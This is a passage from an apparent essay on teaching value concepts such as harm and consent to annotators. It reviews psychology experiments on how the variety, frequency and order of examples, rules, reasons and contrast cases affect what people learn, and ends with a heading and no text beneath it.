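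Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that the narrowing came from memory and attention rather than reasoning about coincidence. They argued that three Dalmatians side by side are easy to compare, so people remember the spots. Everyday examples usually arrive at different times. They repeated the adult experiment with the pictures together, then with each picture on screen for one second at a time. The narrowing appeared when the pictures were together and reversed when they were shown separately. It didn't return when they showed six examples one after another in the same place, although under the size principle six should narrow the word even more than three.

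The table shows the percentage of items of the same everyday kind that people accepted, and which type of trial they saw first. It includes two supplementary experiments by Spencer and colleagues.

| Experiment | How the similar examples appeared | Trials that came first | After one example | After several similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | together | one example | 76 | 16 |
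| Spencer and colleagues, repeat of the original | together | either | 48 | 11 |
| Spencer and colleagues, supplementary 1 | together | three examples | 25 | 17 |
| Spencer and colleagues, supplementary 2 | together | three examples | 16 | 11 |
| Spencer and colleagues, main test | one at a time | three examples | 31 | 53 |
| Spencer and colleagues, six examples | one at a time | six examples | 40 | 52 |

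Spencer and colleagues concluded from the supplementary experiments that trial order made no difference. But the gap between the two columns was under 10 points in both experiments, compared with more than 35 in their repeat of the original. Both experiments showed the pictures together, so timing can't explain why the gap shrank.

### Why the order of the trials mattered

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each to find out which procedural details produced the conflicting results. They varied the timing of the pictures, the order of the trials, whether trials of one type came in a block, and whether the same made-up word appeared on both types of trial. They reproduced each earlier result when they copied its procedure exactly.

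They then combined their experiments with the previous ones in a single statistical model to predict the size of the narrowing effect, measured in standard deviations. Only trial order reliably predicted it (β = −1.44). Putting the three-example trials first reduced the effect by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to cancel it. Timing had a coefficient of −0.16, which was not statistically significant. When the single-example trials came first, people narrowed the word's meaning strongly even if they saw the pictures one at a time.

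The order mainly changed how people interpreted the single example. People who had already seen three green peppers also interpreted a later single pepper narrowly, so the trials differed little or not at all. Lewis and Frank give a pragmatic explanation, based on what listeners assume a speaker is trying to communicate. The experimenters intended each trial to stand alone, but participants may have treated the whole session as one conversation. The single pepper would then count as a fourth matching example, and four would be an even bigger coincidence than three if the word had a broader meaning.

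This explanation doesn't settle why a new word on the single-example trial made no difference. People usually expect different words to have different meanings, so the new word should have signalled a new start. Lewis and Frank suggest that people paid little attention to the words because they weren't tested on the meanings. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the reversal, which occurred only when the three-example trials came first and the pictures appeared one at a time. Lewis and Frank suggest that this version was harder to follow and left people less certain about the first word they learned, but they call this idea highly speculative.

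Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, psychologists at Princeton University, ran an unpublished replication with 511 people, using dogs, birds, fish and flowers. They gave each person only one trial so that earlier trials could not influence the answers. Three similar examples led people to interpret the word more narrowly, whether they saw the examples together or in sequence. The slight difference between the two presentations was in the direction that Spencer and colleagues would predict, but it was not significant. Showing the same picture three times gave no detectably different result from showing three different ones. This does not fit well with the experiment on children, although the adults may have thought the identical pictures showed three separate animals.

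Supporters of the memory explanation have since modeled it. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues simulated fields of neurons in which each example produces a peak of activity. When similar objects appear together, their peaks inhibit the activity around them and become sharper, so the model generalizes narrowly. When the objects appear one at a time, the peaks stay broad. This model fitted the results of Spencer and colleagues, including the reversal, better than the Bayesian model did.

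The neural model also had 19 parameters that the researchers had adjusted by hand, against two for the Bayesian model. Because the extra parameters might explain its better fit, they used a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and predicted the six-example experiment without further adjustment. The neural model did better there too. Still, Jenkins and colleagues fitted only the data from Spencer and colleagues, in which every one-at-a-time experiment began with the trials that had several examples. A model that attributes the reversal to timing has trouble explaining why Lewis and Frank found strong narrowing when they changed the order of the trials but kept the timing the same.

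On balance, the evidence favours the view that several similar examples narrow a word's meaning, and that people carry examples over from one part of a task to the next. The carry-over matters for guidelines. If a page on surgery illustrates consent with three signed forms, annotators may interpret a single form on the next page, about research, in the same narrow way. Using a new term there, such as "permission", might not be enough to make them start afresh. (The order of examples within a single concept raises separate questions, which the next section takes up.)

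The percentages are unlikely to carry over to value concepts. Dogs and peppers belong to familiar nested categories, such as Dalmatian, dog and animal, so people can see what the next level is. Consent has no such hierarchy, and annotators already know the word. The calculation with the firm prior suggests that this knowledge offers some protection, but three examples of the same type could still outweigh it.

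### Spreading the examples out

Variety also depends on how often each example appears. Carvalho, Chen and Yu (2021), in *The distributional properties of exemplars affect category learning and generalization*, taught people categories of invented flowers that changed gradually along a scale of 21 steps, for instance from a diamond-shaped centre to a round one. Everyone learned the main category from the same five flowers at one end of the scale, but how often each flower appeared differed between conditions. In some conditions, one flower appeared far more often than the other four, and it was either the middle one of the five or one at the edge. The researchers then measured how far along the scale people still accepted new flowers.

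With 80 students, the category ended at step 10.6 when the middle flower appeared most often, 11.3 when the flower at the outer edge did, and 12.0 when the flower nearest the other category did. In a second experiment, with 108 adults online, these boundaries were 9.5, 10.0 and 11.3, and the boundary was 11.1 when all five flowers appeared equally often. In both experiments, the category was narrowest when the middle, most typical flower was repeated most, although people in every condition saw the same range of flowers.

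In a third experiment, 121 people learned only one category, from the middle of the scale. Those who saw all the examples equally often again formed a broader category than those who saw the central examples most often, with average widths of 13.4 and 10.0 steps. The comparison between lopsided and other sets showed only a trend, and its statistics look wrong, because the reported t value of 0.93 would normally give a p-value of about 0.35, not 0.084. The evidence that equal frequencies produce a broader category than a central peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for any general benefit of lopsided sets.

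Carvalho and colleagues suggest that people expect examples of a category to become rarer evenly on both sides of its average, and then adjust that expectation to what they see. Frequent examples at the edges make the category seem more variable. This is a reason for someone teaching harm to show small and very large thefts about as often as medium-sized ones.

Expecting a concept to have a single centre can cause a different problem when it has several. Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986), in *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, showed people abstract patterns made of coloured rectangles and described them as paintings by one artist. Some people saw sizes that clustered around an average, while others saw sizes that were nearly always very large or very small. People learned the clustered style faster. Early on, those who saw the extremes responded as though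 the artist favoured medium sizes, which the artist hardly ever used.

If harm includes both assault and fraud, its typical cases fall into more than one cluster. An annotator who has seen only a few examples of each might take something in between, such as a mildly rough and mildly dishonest salesman, to be typical. Showing more examples from each cluster should help, as should telling the annotator that the clusters are separate. Experience with another concept may also help. In a later experiment, people who had first learned a category with members at the extremes then learned a second category of the same shape, while those who had started with an ordinary category at first misread the second as having a single centre. That experiment had only 16 participants, but a further one also found that learning one unusual category made the next unusual one easier to learn.

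### How many examples of each kind

In the consent calculation, a single spoken yes eliminated the narrowest meaning. Real annotators may need more than one such example, because they know guidelines contain mistakes. Xu and Tenenbaum note that learners may discount an anomalous example as an outlier instead of revising the whole concept.

To allow for this in the calculation, suppose the annotator thinks each example has a 5% chance of being a mistake, picked at random from all 100 kinds of case. Under a meaning h, a case inside it then has a probability of 0.95/|h| + 0.05/100, and a case outside it has a probability of 0.05/100. The starting probabilities are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

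| Examples | Signed forms only | Any explicit agreement | Going along as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signed forms, one spoken yes | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Five signed forms, one spoken yes | 0.89 | 0.11 | under 0.001 |
| Five signed forms, two spoken yeses | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.001 |

With two forms, the annotator accepts the spoken yes as genuine, but with five, it looks like an error, and the annotator ends up nearly as sure that only forms count as if the spoken yes had never been shown. A second spoken yes reverses this result, because two independent mistakes of that kind are unlikely. The exact figures depend on the invented 5%, but the pattern suggests that guidelines should include at least two examples of any kind of case that annotators might otherwise leave out, without surrounding them with many easy ones.

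Extra variety can also make the concept too broad. If one of the examples is a patient who silently goes along with an examination, only the widest meaning of the concept covers all the examples, and an annotator who trusts the guideline will accept every other patient who goes along. An example near the boundary can bring in a large class of cases that the teacher never considered, so the teacher should include one only after deciding that the whole class belongs.

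### When annotators copy the examples

Annotators sometimes write cases as well as judge them, and then the examples can affect the data more directly. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language software. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote most of the questions, following instructions that contained about eight examples on average.

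The researchers identified the most common wording among the examples for each benchmark, then looked for it in the questions that crowdworkers wrote. On average, this wording appeared in about 73% of the examples and 61% of the collected data. For one benchmark about how long events last, every example in the instructions used "how long", and so did about 88% of the questions, although crowdworkers could easily have written "for how much time" or "what is the duration of".

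For two of the benchmarks, Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without examples in the instructions. The dominant pattern was much rarer without them, which is good evidence that the examples caused at least part of the repetition. Some of it could still arise because "how long" is the natural way to ask.

Adding more examples didn't necessarily solve the problem. Five of the benchmarks had a relatively large number of examples, yet the pattern was even more common in their crowdworkers' questions than in the instructions. More examples help little if they all look alike, as the size principle would suggest.

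The repetition also affected language models. Parmar and colleagues trained a small version of the language model T5 only on questions that followed the dominant patterns. Across seven benchmarks, one of which used a different model, the average score was 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. When the training data included all the questions, the gap fell from about 14 points to 4, so most of it came from the missing variety and not from the other questions being harder. Larger models had smaller gaps. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the finding about the crowdworkers depends less on the technology.

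The study concerned surface wording, and people who label existing messages as harmful have no wording to copy. The risk is greater when an organisation asks people to invent examples of harm to train or test a classifier. If the guideline's examples are all insults, theirs may be mostly insults too. A test set written from the same guideline would then underrepresent the same kinds of harm, and the classifier would score well on it. In the benchmarks, the dominant patterns were about as common in the test questions as in the training questions.

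Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a varied and growing pool of examples. This suits projects that need people to write many different questions. With a value concept, however, two annotators who disagree about a case may simply have seen different examples. One solution is to give everyone the same small set of anchor examples, with at least two for each kind of case, and rotate only the additional examples.

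## Deciding which examples people see first

Annotators who receive the same anchor examples can still learn different concepts if they see them in a different order. Psychologists call this an order effect. In the word-learning experiments of the previous section, for instance, people learned a narrower meaning from a single pepper if they had already seen three. The effect is called primacy when the earliest examples have extra influence, and recency when the latest ones do.

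A teacher who introduces the concept of harm with three examples of assault may expect a later example of fraud to widen it. That plan would work with some kinds of learner, but people often don't learn that way.

### Learners for whom order makes no difference

An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion whatever the order. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, write the learner's belief in a hypothesis h, after examples e₁ to e_T, as

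P(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ P(h) × P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h) × … × P(e_T | h)

In the hospital example from the previous section, two signed forms and a spoken yes give a probability of 0.96 that "consent" means any explicit agreement. The probability is the same whether the spoken yes comes first, second or last, because the calculation multiplies the same factors in each case and their order doesn't affect the product.

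A plain average doesn't depend on the order of the examples, because adding them in a different order gives the same sum. The exemplar model's total similarity doesn't depend on order either, as long as the model's settings stay fixed. Order would matter to an ideal learner only if it carried information, for instance because the teacher always put the clearest case first.

Unlike these ideals, real learners consider only a few hypotheses at a time and build new ideas out of earlier ones. What they notice in an example depends on what they have just seen. They may also keep a running impression, which they adjust after each example without going back over the old ones.

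### Dropping the right hypothesis too early

The Bayesian calculation works only if the learner keeps every hypothesis available. Suppose the hospital annotator can remember only the currently most probable meaning of "consent". After two signed forms, "signed forms only" has a probability of 0.85 and "any explicit agreement" has 0.13, so the annotator keeps the first and forgets the second. The spoken yes then contradicts the only meaning left, so the annotator has to search for a new one or decide that the example is a mistake. If the spoken yes had come first, "any explicit agreement" would have been the most probable meaning, at 0.81, and both forms would have fitted it.

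People did something similar in an experiment by Thaker and colleagues, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues later modelled. Participants saw examples of an unknown number concept one at a time and predicted which other numbers from 1 to 100 belonged to it. Some saw 30, 31 and 33, followed by 24, 21, 36 and 39. They settled on something like "numbers around 30" and kept to it, although the later examples were all multiples of three. Others saw the same seven numbers with 31 in sixth place. They settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31, even though it had been given as an example of the concept.

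Psychologists call this anchoring. It was stronger when participants had to memorise three unrelated numbers during the task. This is good evidence that limited mental resources contribute to it, because a memory task should not change anyone's beliefs about which number concepts are plausible.

The model uses a language model to propose hypotheses in English and in computer code, keeps a limited pool of them, and revises the pool after each example. With 70 hypotheses it reproduced the difference between the two orders, and with 20 it reproduced the stronger anchoring of distracted people. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested it on a task in which people worked out small algorithms from examples. The version that took the examples in sequence matched people's accuracy better than a version that considered them all at once.

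Annotators may ignore a fraud in the same way if it comes after five assaults.

### Building on the first idea

Order has an even larger effect when a concept has parts. In four online experiments with a total of 570 people, a "magic egg" marked with stripes and spots bumped into a stick and changed the stick's length. The hidden rule in the first experiment was

new length = (stripes × old length) − spots

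Participants saw six collisions in two sets of three. After each set they wrote down their best guess at the rule and predicted the results of eight new collisions. One group began with an easy set, which involved only the stripes, and then saw a harder set in which the spots mattered too. Another group saw the two sets in the opposite order. The earlier collisions stayed on the screen, so by the end both groups could see all six.

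The first two experiments, which differed only in whether stripes or spots were the multiplier, gave the same result. People who started with the easy set matched the hidden rule on 44.7% of their final predictions, compared with 22.6% for those who started with the hard one. The gap was wider when people had to state the rule. About 38% of the easy-first group got it right, compared with 6% of the hard-first group.

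The written guesses suggest why. Among people who had worked out from the easy set that one feature multiplies the length, 79% later found the whole rule. They could keep "stripes multiply" and only had to work out what the spots did. In the hard-first group, 89% began with a complicated guess, such as one outcome for more stripes than spots, another for equal numbers and a third for more spots. Nearly half of the group still gave a complicated account after seeing the easy set. The researchers compare this to a garden-path sentence, whose opening words lead the reader to a wrong interpretation that is hard to abandon.

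Their computer model stores ideas that have worked and reuses them as building blocks. It reproduced the difference between the groups. A Bayesian model with the same basic vocabulary but no store of earlier ideas did not, because it tended to find the full rule in either order.

What people learned first did not fully determine which rule they stated, however. In another version, the six collisions fitted both the hidden rule and a rival rule that subtracts the spots before multiplying. When people learned about the multiplication first, 25.4% stated the hidden rule and almost nobody stated the rival. Learning about the subtraction first reduced the share who stated the hidden rule to 8.7%, but only five people stated the rival, which should have become popular if people simply built on whatever came first. Most people apparently found it unnatural to subtract first, whatever order the evidence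 came in.

Consent has parts too, if it requires agreement, the capacity to decide and freedom from deception. Suppose the first example is a drunk man who agrees to a loan after the lender lies about the interest rate. Annotators who see this labelled "no consent" can't tell whether the reason is the drink, the lie or the combination. The egg experiments suggest starting with a sober man who hears the lie, then a drunk man who hears the truth, and leaving the combined case until later.

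### What neighbouring examples bring out

Placing two examples next to each other can change what people notice about both. Carvalho and Goldstone (2022), in *A Computational Model of Context-Dependent Encodings During Category Learning*, distinguish between blocked study, in which members of one category follow one another, and interleaved study, in which the categories alternate. Blocking draws attention to what members of a category share, and interleaving to what separates the categories. Interleaving therefore tends to work better for categories that look alike, and blocking for categories whose members look different from one another.

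In standard exemplar models, attention to a feature depends on how useful it is across the whole category, and largely not on what came just before. In Carvalho and Goldstone's model, each remembered example has its own attention weights, which depend on the previous example and its label. The model fitted the results of three studies of blocking and interleaving better than two well-known rivals, and its weights matched where learners had looked during training. If annotators learn the same way, those who see a fraud just after an honest sale will remember the lie clearly, while those who see the same fraud after an assault may remember little more than that someone lost out.

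In *Order of Presentation Effects in Learning Color Categories*, Sandhofer and Doumas (2008) describe an experiment that combined blocking with a gradual increase in difficulty. They taught red, green and yellow to 42 two-year-olds, who find colour words surprisingly hard. In a typical trial, a child saw an object, such as a large red cup, heard that it was red, and then chose which of two other objects was also red. In the easy trials, the right choice was a smaller copy of the first object. In the harder ones, it shared only the colour, such as a red apple. All the children had the same 18 trials, in one of three orders. The scores below are the average number of colours, out of three, that children could pick out before and after training.

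| Order of the 18 trials | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One colour at a time, easy trials first | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| One colour at a time, easy and hard trials mixed | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| Colours mixed, easy trials first | 1.21 | 1.64 |

Only the first group improved significantly, but the other two also improved somewhat. With 14 children per group, that doesn't establish that the first order beat the other two on the final test. The training trials provide stronger evidence, because the first group made significantly fewer mistakes than each of the others on both easy and hard trials.

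Sandhofer and Doumas then trained a computer model on the same three orders. The model learns by comparing objects and keeping what they have in common. It learned the categories only from the first order, which started with near-identical objects. It rarely chose the wrong object at the start, and later comparisons removed the irrelevant features until only colour remained. When the trials were mixed, it made wrong matches early and learned from those too.

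When examples of the same kind of harm look different on the surface, a teacher can show them side by side. Showing annotators one fraud and then a less obvious one gives them a chance to see what frauds have in common. Many will not make the comparison if one fraud comes third and the other ninth.

### Running averages and the last example

A learner who cannot remember every example can keep a running average instead. Write m for the current average, x for the new example and r for the update rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each example,

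new m = m + r × (x − m)

A plain average also has this form if r shrinks with each example, to one half for the second, one third for the third, and so on. All the examples then count equally. If r stays at 0.2, each new example gets a weight of 0.2 and multiplies the weight of every earlier example by 0.8.

Suppose a learner takes the first of ten examples as its starting estimate, then moves the estimate 20% of the way toward each later example. After nine updates, the first example has a weight of 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. The second starts with a weight of 0.2, which the eight remaining updates reduce to 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.03.

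| Example | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 8th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average, r = 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

This learner shows both primacy and recency. The last example counts most, but the first counts about four times as much as the second because nothing came before it. The order of examples can therefore change the concept considerably. For five grave harms with a severity of 8 and five minor ones with a severity of 2, the plain average is 5, but the running average ends at 4.0 if the grave harms come first and at 6.0 if they come last.

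The first example loses its extra influence if the learner already has an idea of the concept, as annotators usually do. The learner then starts from that idea, which still has a weight of 0.11 after ten examples, while the first example's weight falls to 0.03, the lowest of all.

Babies provide some evidence for running updates. In *Primacy/recency effects in infant categorisation*, Gliozzi, Althaus and colleagues (2013) showed 104 ten-month-olds eight drawings of invented animals, then a pair of drawings, one average and one unusual. Infants tend to look longer at what is new, so a preference for the unusual animal suggests that they had formed a category around the average one. Infants spent 41.7% of their looking time on the average animal when the first and last of the eight drawings had been close to the average, and 51.4%, no different from chance, when both had been extreme.

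That design could not separate the effect of the first drawing from that of the last, because the two were always of the same type. In a follow-up study, *Infant categorization as a dynamic process linked to memory*, Althaus, Gliozzi and colleagues (2020) found that the last drawing decided the result. Infants preferred the unusual animal only if the last drawing had been close to the average.

In both groups' model, the update rate rises with the distance between the new example and the learner's current idea, so a surprising example changes the idea more than a familiar one. A fraud after a run of assaults would then have extra influence, but the people in the number experiment dismissed their surprising example. The infants' preference may also have been short-lived, since in the earlier study it had already changed by the second pair of drawings.

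Adults have shown the opposite bias. In five experiments, people watched and reproduced a series of lines that grew steadily longer or shorter. When they later estimated the average length, their answers were too close to the early lines. A constant update rate would have pulled the estimates towards the later lines. For the early lines to count more, the rate must fall faster than it does for a plain average, as it might if people stopped paying attention once they thought they knew the category. A teacher can't tell in advance which bias will dominate, so it is sensible to avoid accidentally putting an extreme case first or last.

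### Typical members first or a fair sample throughout

The most common choice teachers face is whether to begin with typical members or with a sample of everything the concept covers. Elio and Anderson (1984) compared the two directly in *The effects of information order and learning mode on schema abstraction*. They invented a Dolphin Club and a Koala Club, and described 40 members of each by job, marital status, education, hobby and taste in music. No single feature decided who belonged to which club. In each club, 16 members belonged to one common type and the other 24 to four rarer types.

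Students learned the members in four blocks, with ten from each club per block, and took a test after every block. The conditions differed only in how the members were spread over the blocks:

- In the typical-first condition, eight of the first ten members of each club were of the common type, and the rarer types arrived gradually in the second and third blocks.
- In the representative condition, every block had the same mixture as the whole club.
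- In the late condition, the first and third blocks of the typical-first order changed places.

By the end of the first experiment, everyone had studied the same 80 people. Elio and Anderson reasonably expected the representative samples to work best. Earlier work had found that people generalize better after varied training, and a learner who has seen only robins and sparrows would probably not recognize a penguin as a bird.

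The table gives final accuracy in all three experiments.

| Experiment and task | Typical first | Representative | Typical block late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sort the members | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2: sort, and write down what decides membership | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3: sort the members | 0.83 | 0.80 | – |
| 3: sort, and mark which features matter | 0.77 | 0.87 | – |

In Experiment 1, which had 45 students, those who saw typical examples first did best. Accuracy differed only marginally (p = 0.09), but the students had also rated how typical each person was of the club, and a score based on those ratings differed significantly, at 3.55 for typical first, 2.22 for representative and 2.70 for late. The typical-first students also scored higher on the rarer types, so starting with a narrow set of examples had not made them worse at the rest of the category. They gave higher ratings to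 the clubs' prototypes too, which none of the students had studied, so they had probably not just memorised more members. The weaker result for the late condition suggests that the typical block helped because it came first.

Experiment 2 did not reproduce this result. Its 40 students followed the same procedure, except that after each test they wrote down what they thought decided membership. Accuracy was almost the same for all three orders. A fourth group began with ten near-perfect examples of each club, and one student in it complained that the "Koala Club is letting in a higher class of people now". This group had the lowest accuracy, 0.76, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

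Elio and Anderson suspected that the writing had made students look for rules. For Experiment 3 they recruited 64 students and asked half of them to mark, after each test, which features counted towards membership of each club. The effect of order now depended on the task (p < 0.04 for accuracy). Students who marked features did better with representative samples, and students who only sorted did slightly better with typical members first.

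Elio and Anderson attribute this to the two groups storing different things. People who just sort cases pick up shared patterns automatically, which is easiest when the first cases are alike. As they see later cases, they drop features from the pattern one at a time. If they have seen several married golfers with college degrees, a married golfer who left school early leads them to drop only the degree. People who look for a rule remember mainly the features they think are relevant, so if their first rule fits only the common type, they lack the information to correct it. A mixed first block makes them less likely to dismiss a feature too soon.

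This account is plausible, but it rests on a small effect, and Elio and Anderson thought of it only after the second experiment failed to replicate the first. Among students who only sorted, the advantage of typical members fell from 11 percentage points in Experiment 1 to 3 points in Experiment 3. Neither the order nor the task affected performance on the prototypes.

Still, it is relevant to guidelines, because annotators usually have a written definition and often have to give a reason for each label. They are more like the students who looked for rules than those who only sorted, so a first page of only assaults is the riskier choice for them.

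### When to bring in exceptions

Exceptions raise a similar question, and there is evidence for showing them later. In *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021) taught people which flowers preferred sun and which preferred shade. Each category had a prototype, two flowers close to it, and an exception that looked more like the other category's prototype. One group saw the exceptions in the first of three training blocks, and the other saw them only from the second block on.

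On the final test, the group that saw the exceptions early sorted them no better than chance (about 53% correct, based on the fitted odds), while the delayed group did better than chance (about 68%). The delayed group was also better at sorting the prototypes. Heffernan and colleagues suggest that people need to know the general pattern before an exception can surprise them, and that the surprise helps them store the exception separately.

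Nearly all of the gain on the test came from one of the two exceptions. The delayed group got it right about 70% of the time. The early group got it right about 31% of the time, because they kept applying the general pattern to it. The other exception looked more like the rest of its own category, and delaying it didn't help. The delayed group had also seen its exceptions more recently on average, so fresher memory may explain part of the result.

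Mezzadri, Reynaud-Bouret and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization*, studied how the order of examples affects the concept itself. Their 216 participants sorted coloured shapes, using the much-studied design with nine training cases. The rule-based order began with the cases that followed a simple rule (striped shapes in one category, plain shapes in the other) and ended with the two exceptions. In the similarity-based order, each case resembled the one before it as closely as possible.

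People learned faster with the rule-based order, although the difference fell just short of significance in one of the statistical tests. Once they had learned the nine cases, the two groups were equally accurate on them, but people who had seen the rule-following cases first followed the stripes rule more closely when sorting new shapes. That rule best described how 42% of them sorted, compared with 30% of the similarity-based group, where the largest share (40%) went by resemblance to the nearest known case. The groups differed significantly in average closeness to the rule, but not in these shares.

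This result matters for anyone who checks annotators only on the guideline's own examples, because two groups can label all of those examples correctly and still apply the concept differently to the next case.

Mezzadri and colleagues also found that people learned faster, and later remembered the training cases better, when the cases came in the same order in every round of practice with feedback. People learned most slowly when the order was based on similarity and changed each round.

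The flower and number experiments seem to support opposite advice, since delaying an exception helped in the first but led people to ignore it in the second. The most likely reason is feedback. People who sorted an exceptional flower wrongly found out immediately and saw the same flower again many times. The 31 appeared only once, and nobody told participants that their concept was wrong. A written guideline is like the number task, while a training programme in which annotators practise and receive corrections is more like the flower task.

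### Choosing an order for a value concept

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial categories, such as clubs, flowers, numbers and eggs. The experimenters fixed the correct answers in advance, and most participants had no prior knowledge of the categories and no stake in the outcome. No experiment described here tested the order of examples of harm or consent. The following choices are therefore starting points, which a teacher should test on the people who will apply the concept.

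| Learner and concept | What to show first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts many cases with feedback and gives no reasons; the concept has one centre | Typical cases, with variation soon after | This order did best in the first club experiment |
| Has a definition, or must explain each label | A representative sample | People who look for rules are slow to repair a narrow one |
| Any learner; the concept has several separate centres, such as assault, fraud and neglect | One clear case of each kind | A kind that arrives late may look like a mistake |
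| Any learner; the concept combines several conditions, as consent does | Cases that vary one condition at a time | People reuse a part they have already understood |
| Reads each example once, without feedback | Important exceptions near the start, with a note that they count | A single late exception is easy to ignore |
| Practises repeatedly, with corrections | Ordinary cases, then exceptions | The general pattern makes exceptions stand out |

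When two rows give different advice, the choice should usually depend on how people will study the examples. Showing ordinary cases first may suit a concept with rare exceptions, but it relies on a later round to correct annotators, and there won't be one if they only read a page and start work.

A short guideline on harm would therefore start with three clear examples: an assault, a fraud and a case of neglect. A second fraud could come right after a hard but honest bargain, so that the lie stands out, and a second case of neglect right after an accident nobody could have prevented. The last example before the real work begins should be an ordinary one, in case it has more influence than the rest. The order still has to be chosen when all the examples are on one page, because people in the egg experiments could scroll back to every collision and many still kept their first idea. Language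 models also respond to the order of examples in a prompt, but an order that suits people may not suit them, so the teacher should test that separately.

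## Adding a rule, reasons and contrast cases

Even well-chosen examples in a good order leave part of the teacher's meaning open, because a label gives the verdict on a case without the grounds for it. Suppose a guideline describes a patient who agrees to an operation after her doctor has told her, falsely, that no drug would help. The guideline labels this "no consent". An annotator could put the label down to the lie, the doctor's authority, the patient's fear or the seriousness of surgery. A teacher can narrow them down in three ways:

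- A rule, such as "agreement obtained by a lie is not consent", names the feature that matters.
- A reason explains why the feature matters in this case: she would have refused the operation if she had known about the drug. An annotator can infer that a lie about the doctor's golf handicap would probably not count.
- A contrast case differs from an anchor example in one relevant feature and takes the opposite label. If the doctor is right that no drug would help, and everything else stays the same, the patient consents. Her fear, the surgery and the doctor's authority are present in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

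Without such help, people often settle on an explanation that fits only some of the examples. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to grid puzzles. In each puzzle, people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. To reconstruct the rule behind a wrong answer, the researchers had a language model edit a program for the correct rule, and kept the edited programs that produced exactly that answer. They found such programs for about half of the 7,402 wrong attempts.

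About 21% of the reconstructed answers came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. The analysis of example order covered one half of the puzzles, and in that half 41% of these partial rules fitted the first example or first few examples and failed on later ones. Another 1.7% of the answers came from rules that fitted every example but differed from the puzzle's official solution. Those people couldn't have learned from the examples that they were wrong. The method can't show how anyone arrived at a rule, and often more than one program fitted an answer.

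### Learning from near misses

The idea of teaching with contrast cases comes from Patrick Winston, whose 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT described a program that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. To teach it "arch", Winston first showed it two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The program recorded the parts and their relations but could not determine which ones mattered.

Winston then showed the program near misses, which are not arches because of one important difference. In one, the third block lay on the ground. The program compared this with its description, found that the support was missing, and marked support as essential. In another, the two uprights touched, so the program added that they must not. It then learned from another real arch, with a wedge on top, that the top piece could have a different shape.

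The method depends on contrast cases that differ from the anchor example in few features. If a case differs in d features, any one or combination of them could explain the new label, so there are 2ᵈ − 1 possible explanations. Going from one difference to three raises the number of explanations from one to seven.

Contrast cases for a value concept are hard to limit to a single difference. Taking a threat out of a story also makes the person in it less frightened, so a teacher may need to add a reason to show which change matters. A contrast case also shows that a feature matters in one setting, but not whether it matters in others. An annotator who learns that a lie invalidates consent to surgery might still wonder whether a lie told to a house buyer invalidates consent to the sale, and a rule can answer that with less work than a long series of pairs.

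### Why a rule still needs cases

In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Nobody can deduce the answer to a doubtful case from the word "vehicle", so someone has to decide, usually by asking what the rule is for.

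Lon Fuller replied in the same year with a harder case, in which local patriots want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, yet it isn't obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller argued that a rule's purpose matters even where its words seem clear. When a guideline includes reasons, annotators can see some of its purpose.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave language models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, split into 177 rules. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two models with downloadable weights, usually chose the same label. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement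 was 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 when the team had labelled the whole collection of 4,000 posts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because choosing the better of two decisions is a different task from labelling. But the disputed posts seem to fall in something like a penumbra, where the written policy evidently left the decision open for people too.

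### The arguments for rules and for precedents

The best argument for teaching by rule is that a rule covers cases nobody thought to include. One sentence about lies covers the surgeon, the house seller and the lender, even if the teacher would have left some of them out of a set of examples. People can read a rule before they act, argue against it and change it in one place. If two annotators disagree, they can discuss the rule as well as their impressions.

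Precedents, past decisions that guide new ones, are more useful when people know the right verdict but can't explain why it's right. Members of an online community may agree on which comments are out of place but fail to write a rule that identifies them. A precedent also keeps details that a rule leaves out. A group can agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it, and anyone checking later can see which earlier cases supported it.

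No two cases are identical, though, so anyone applying a precedent has to know which similarities matter. The old case alone may not make that clear, but a rule or a recorded reason can. Following precedent also repeats old mistakes until somebody finds and corrects them.

### Testing precedents against written rules

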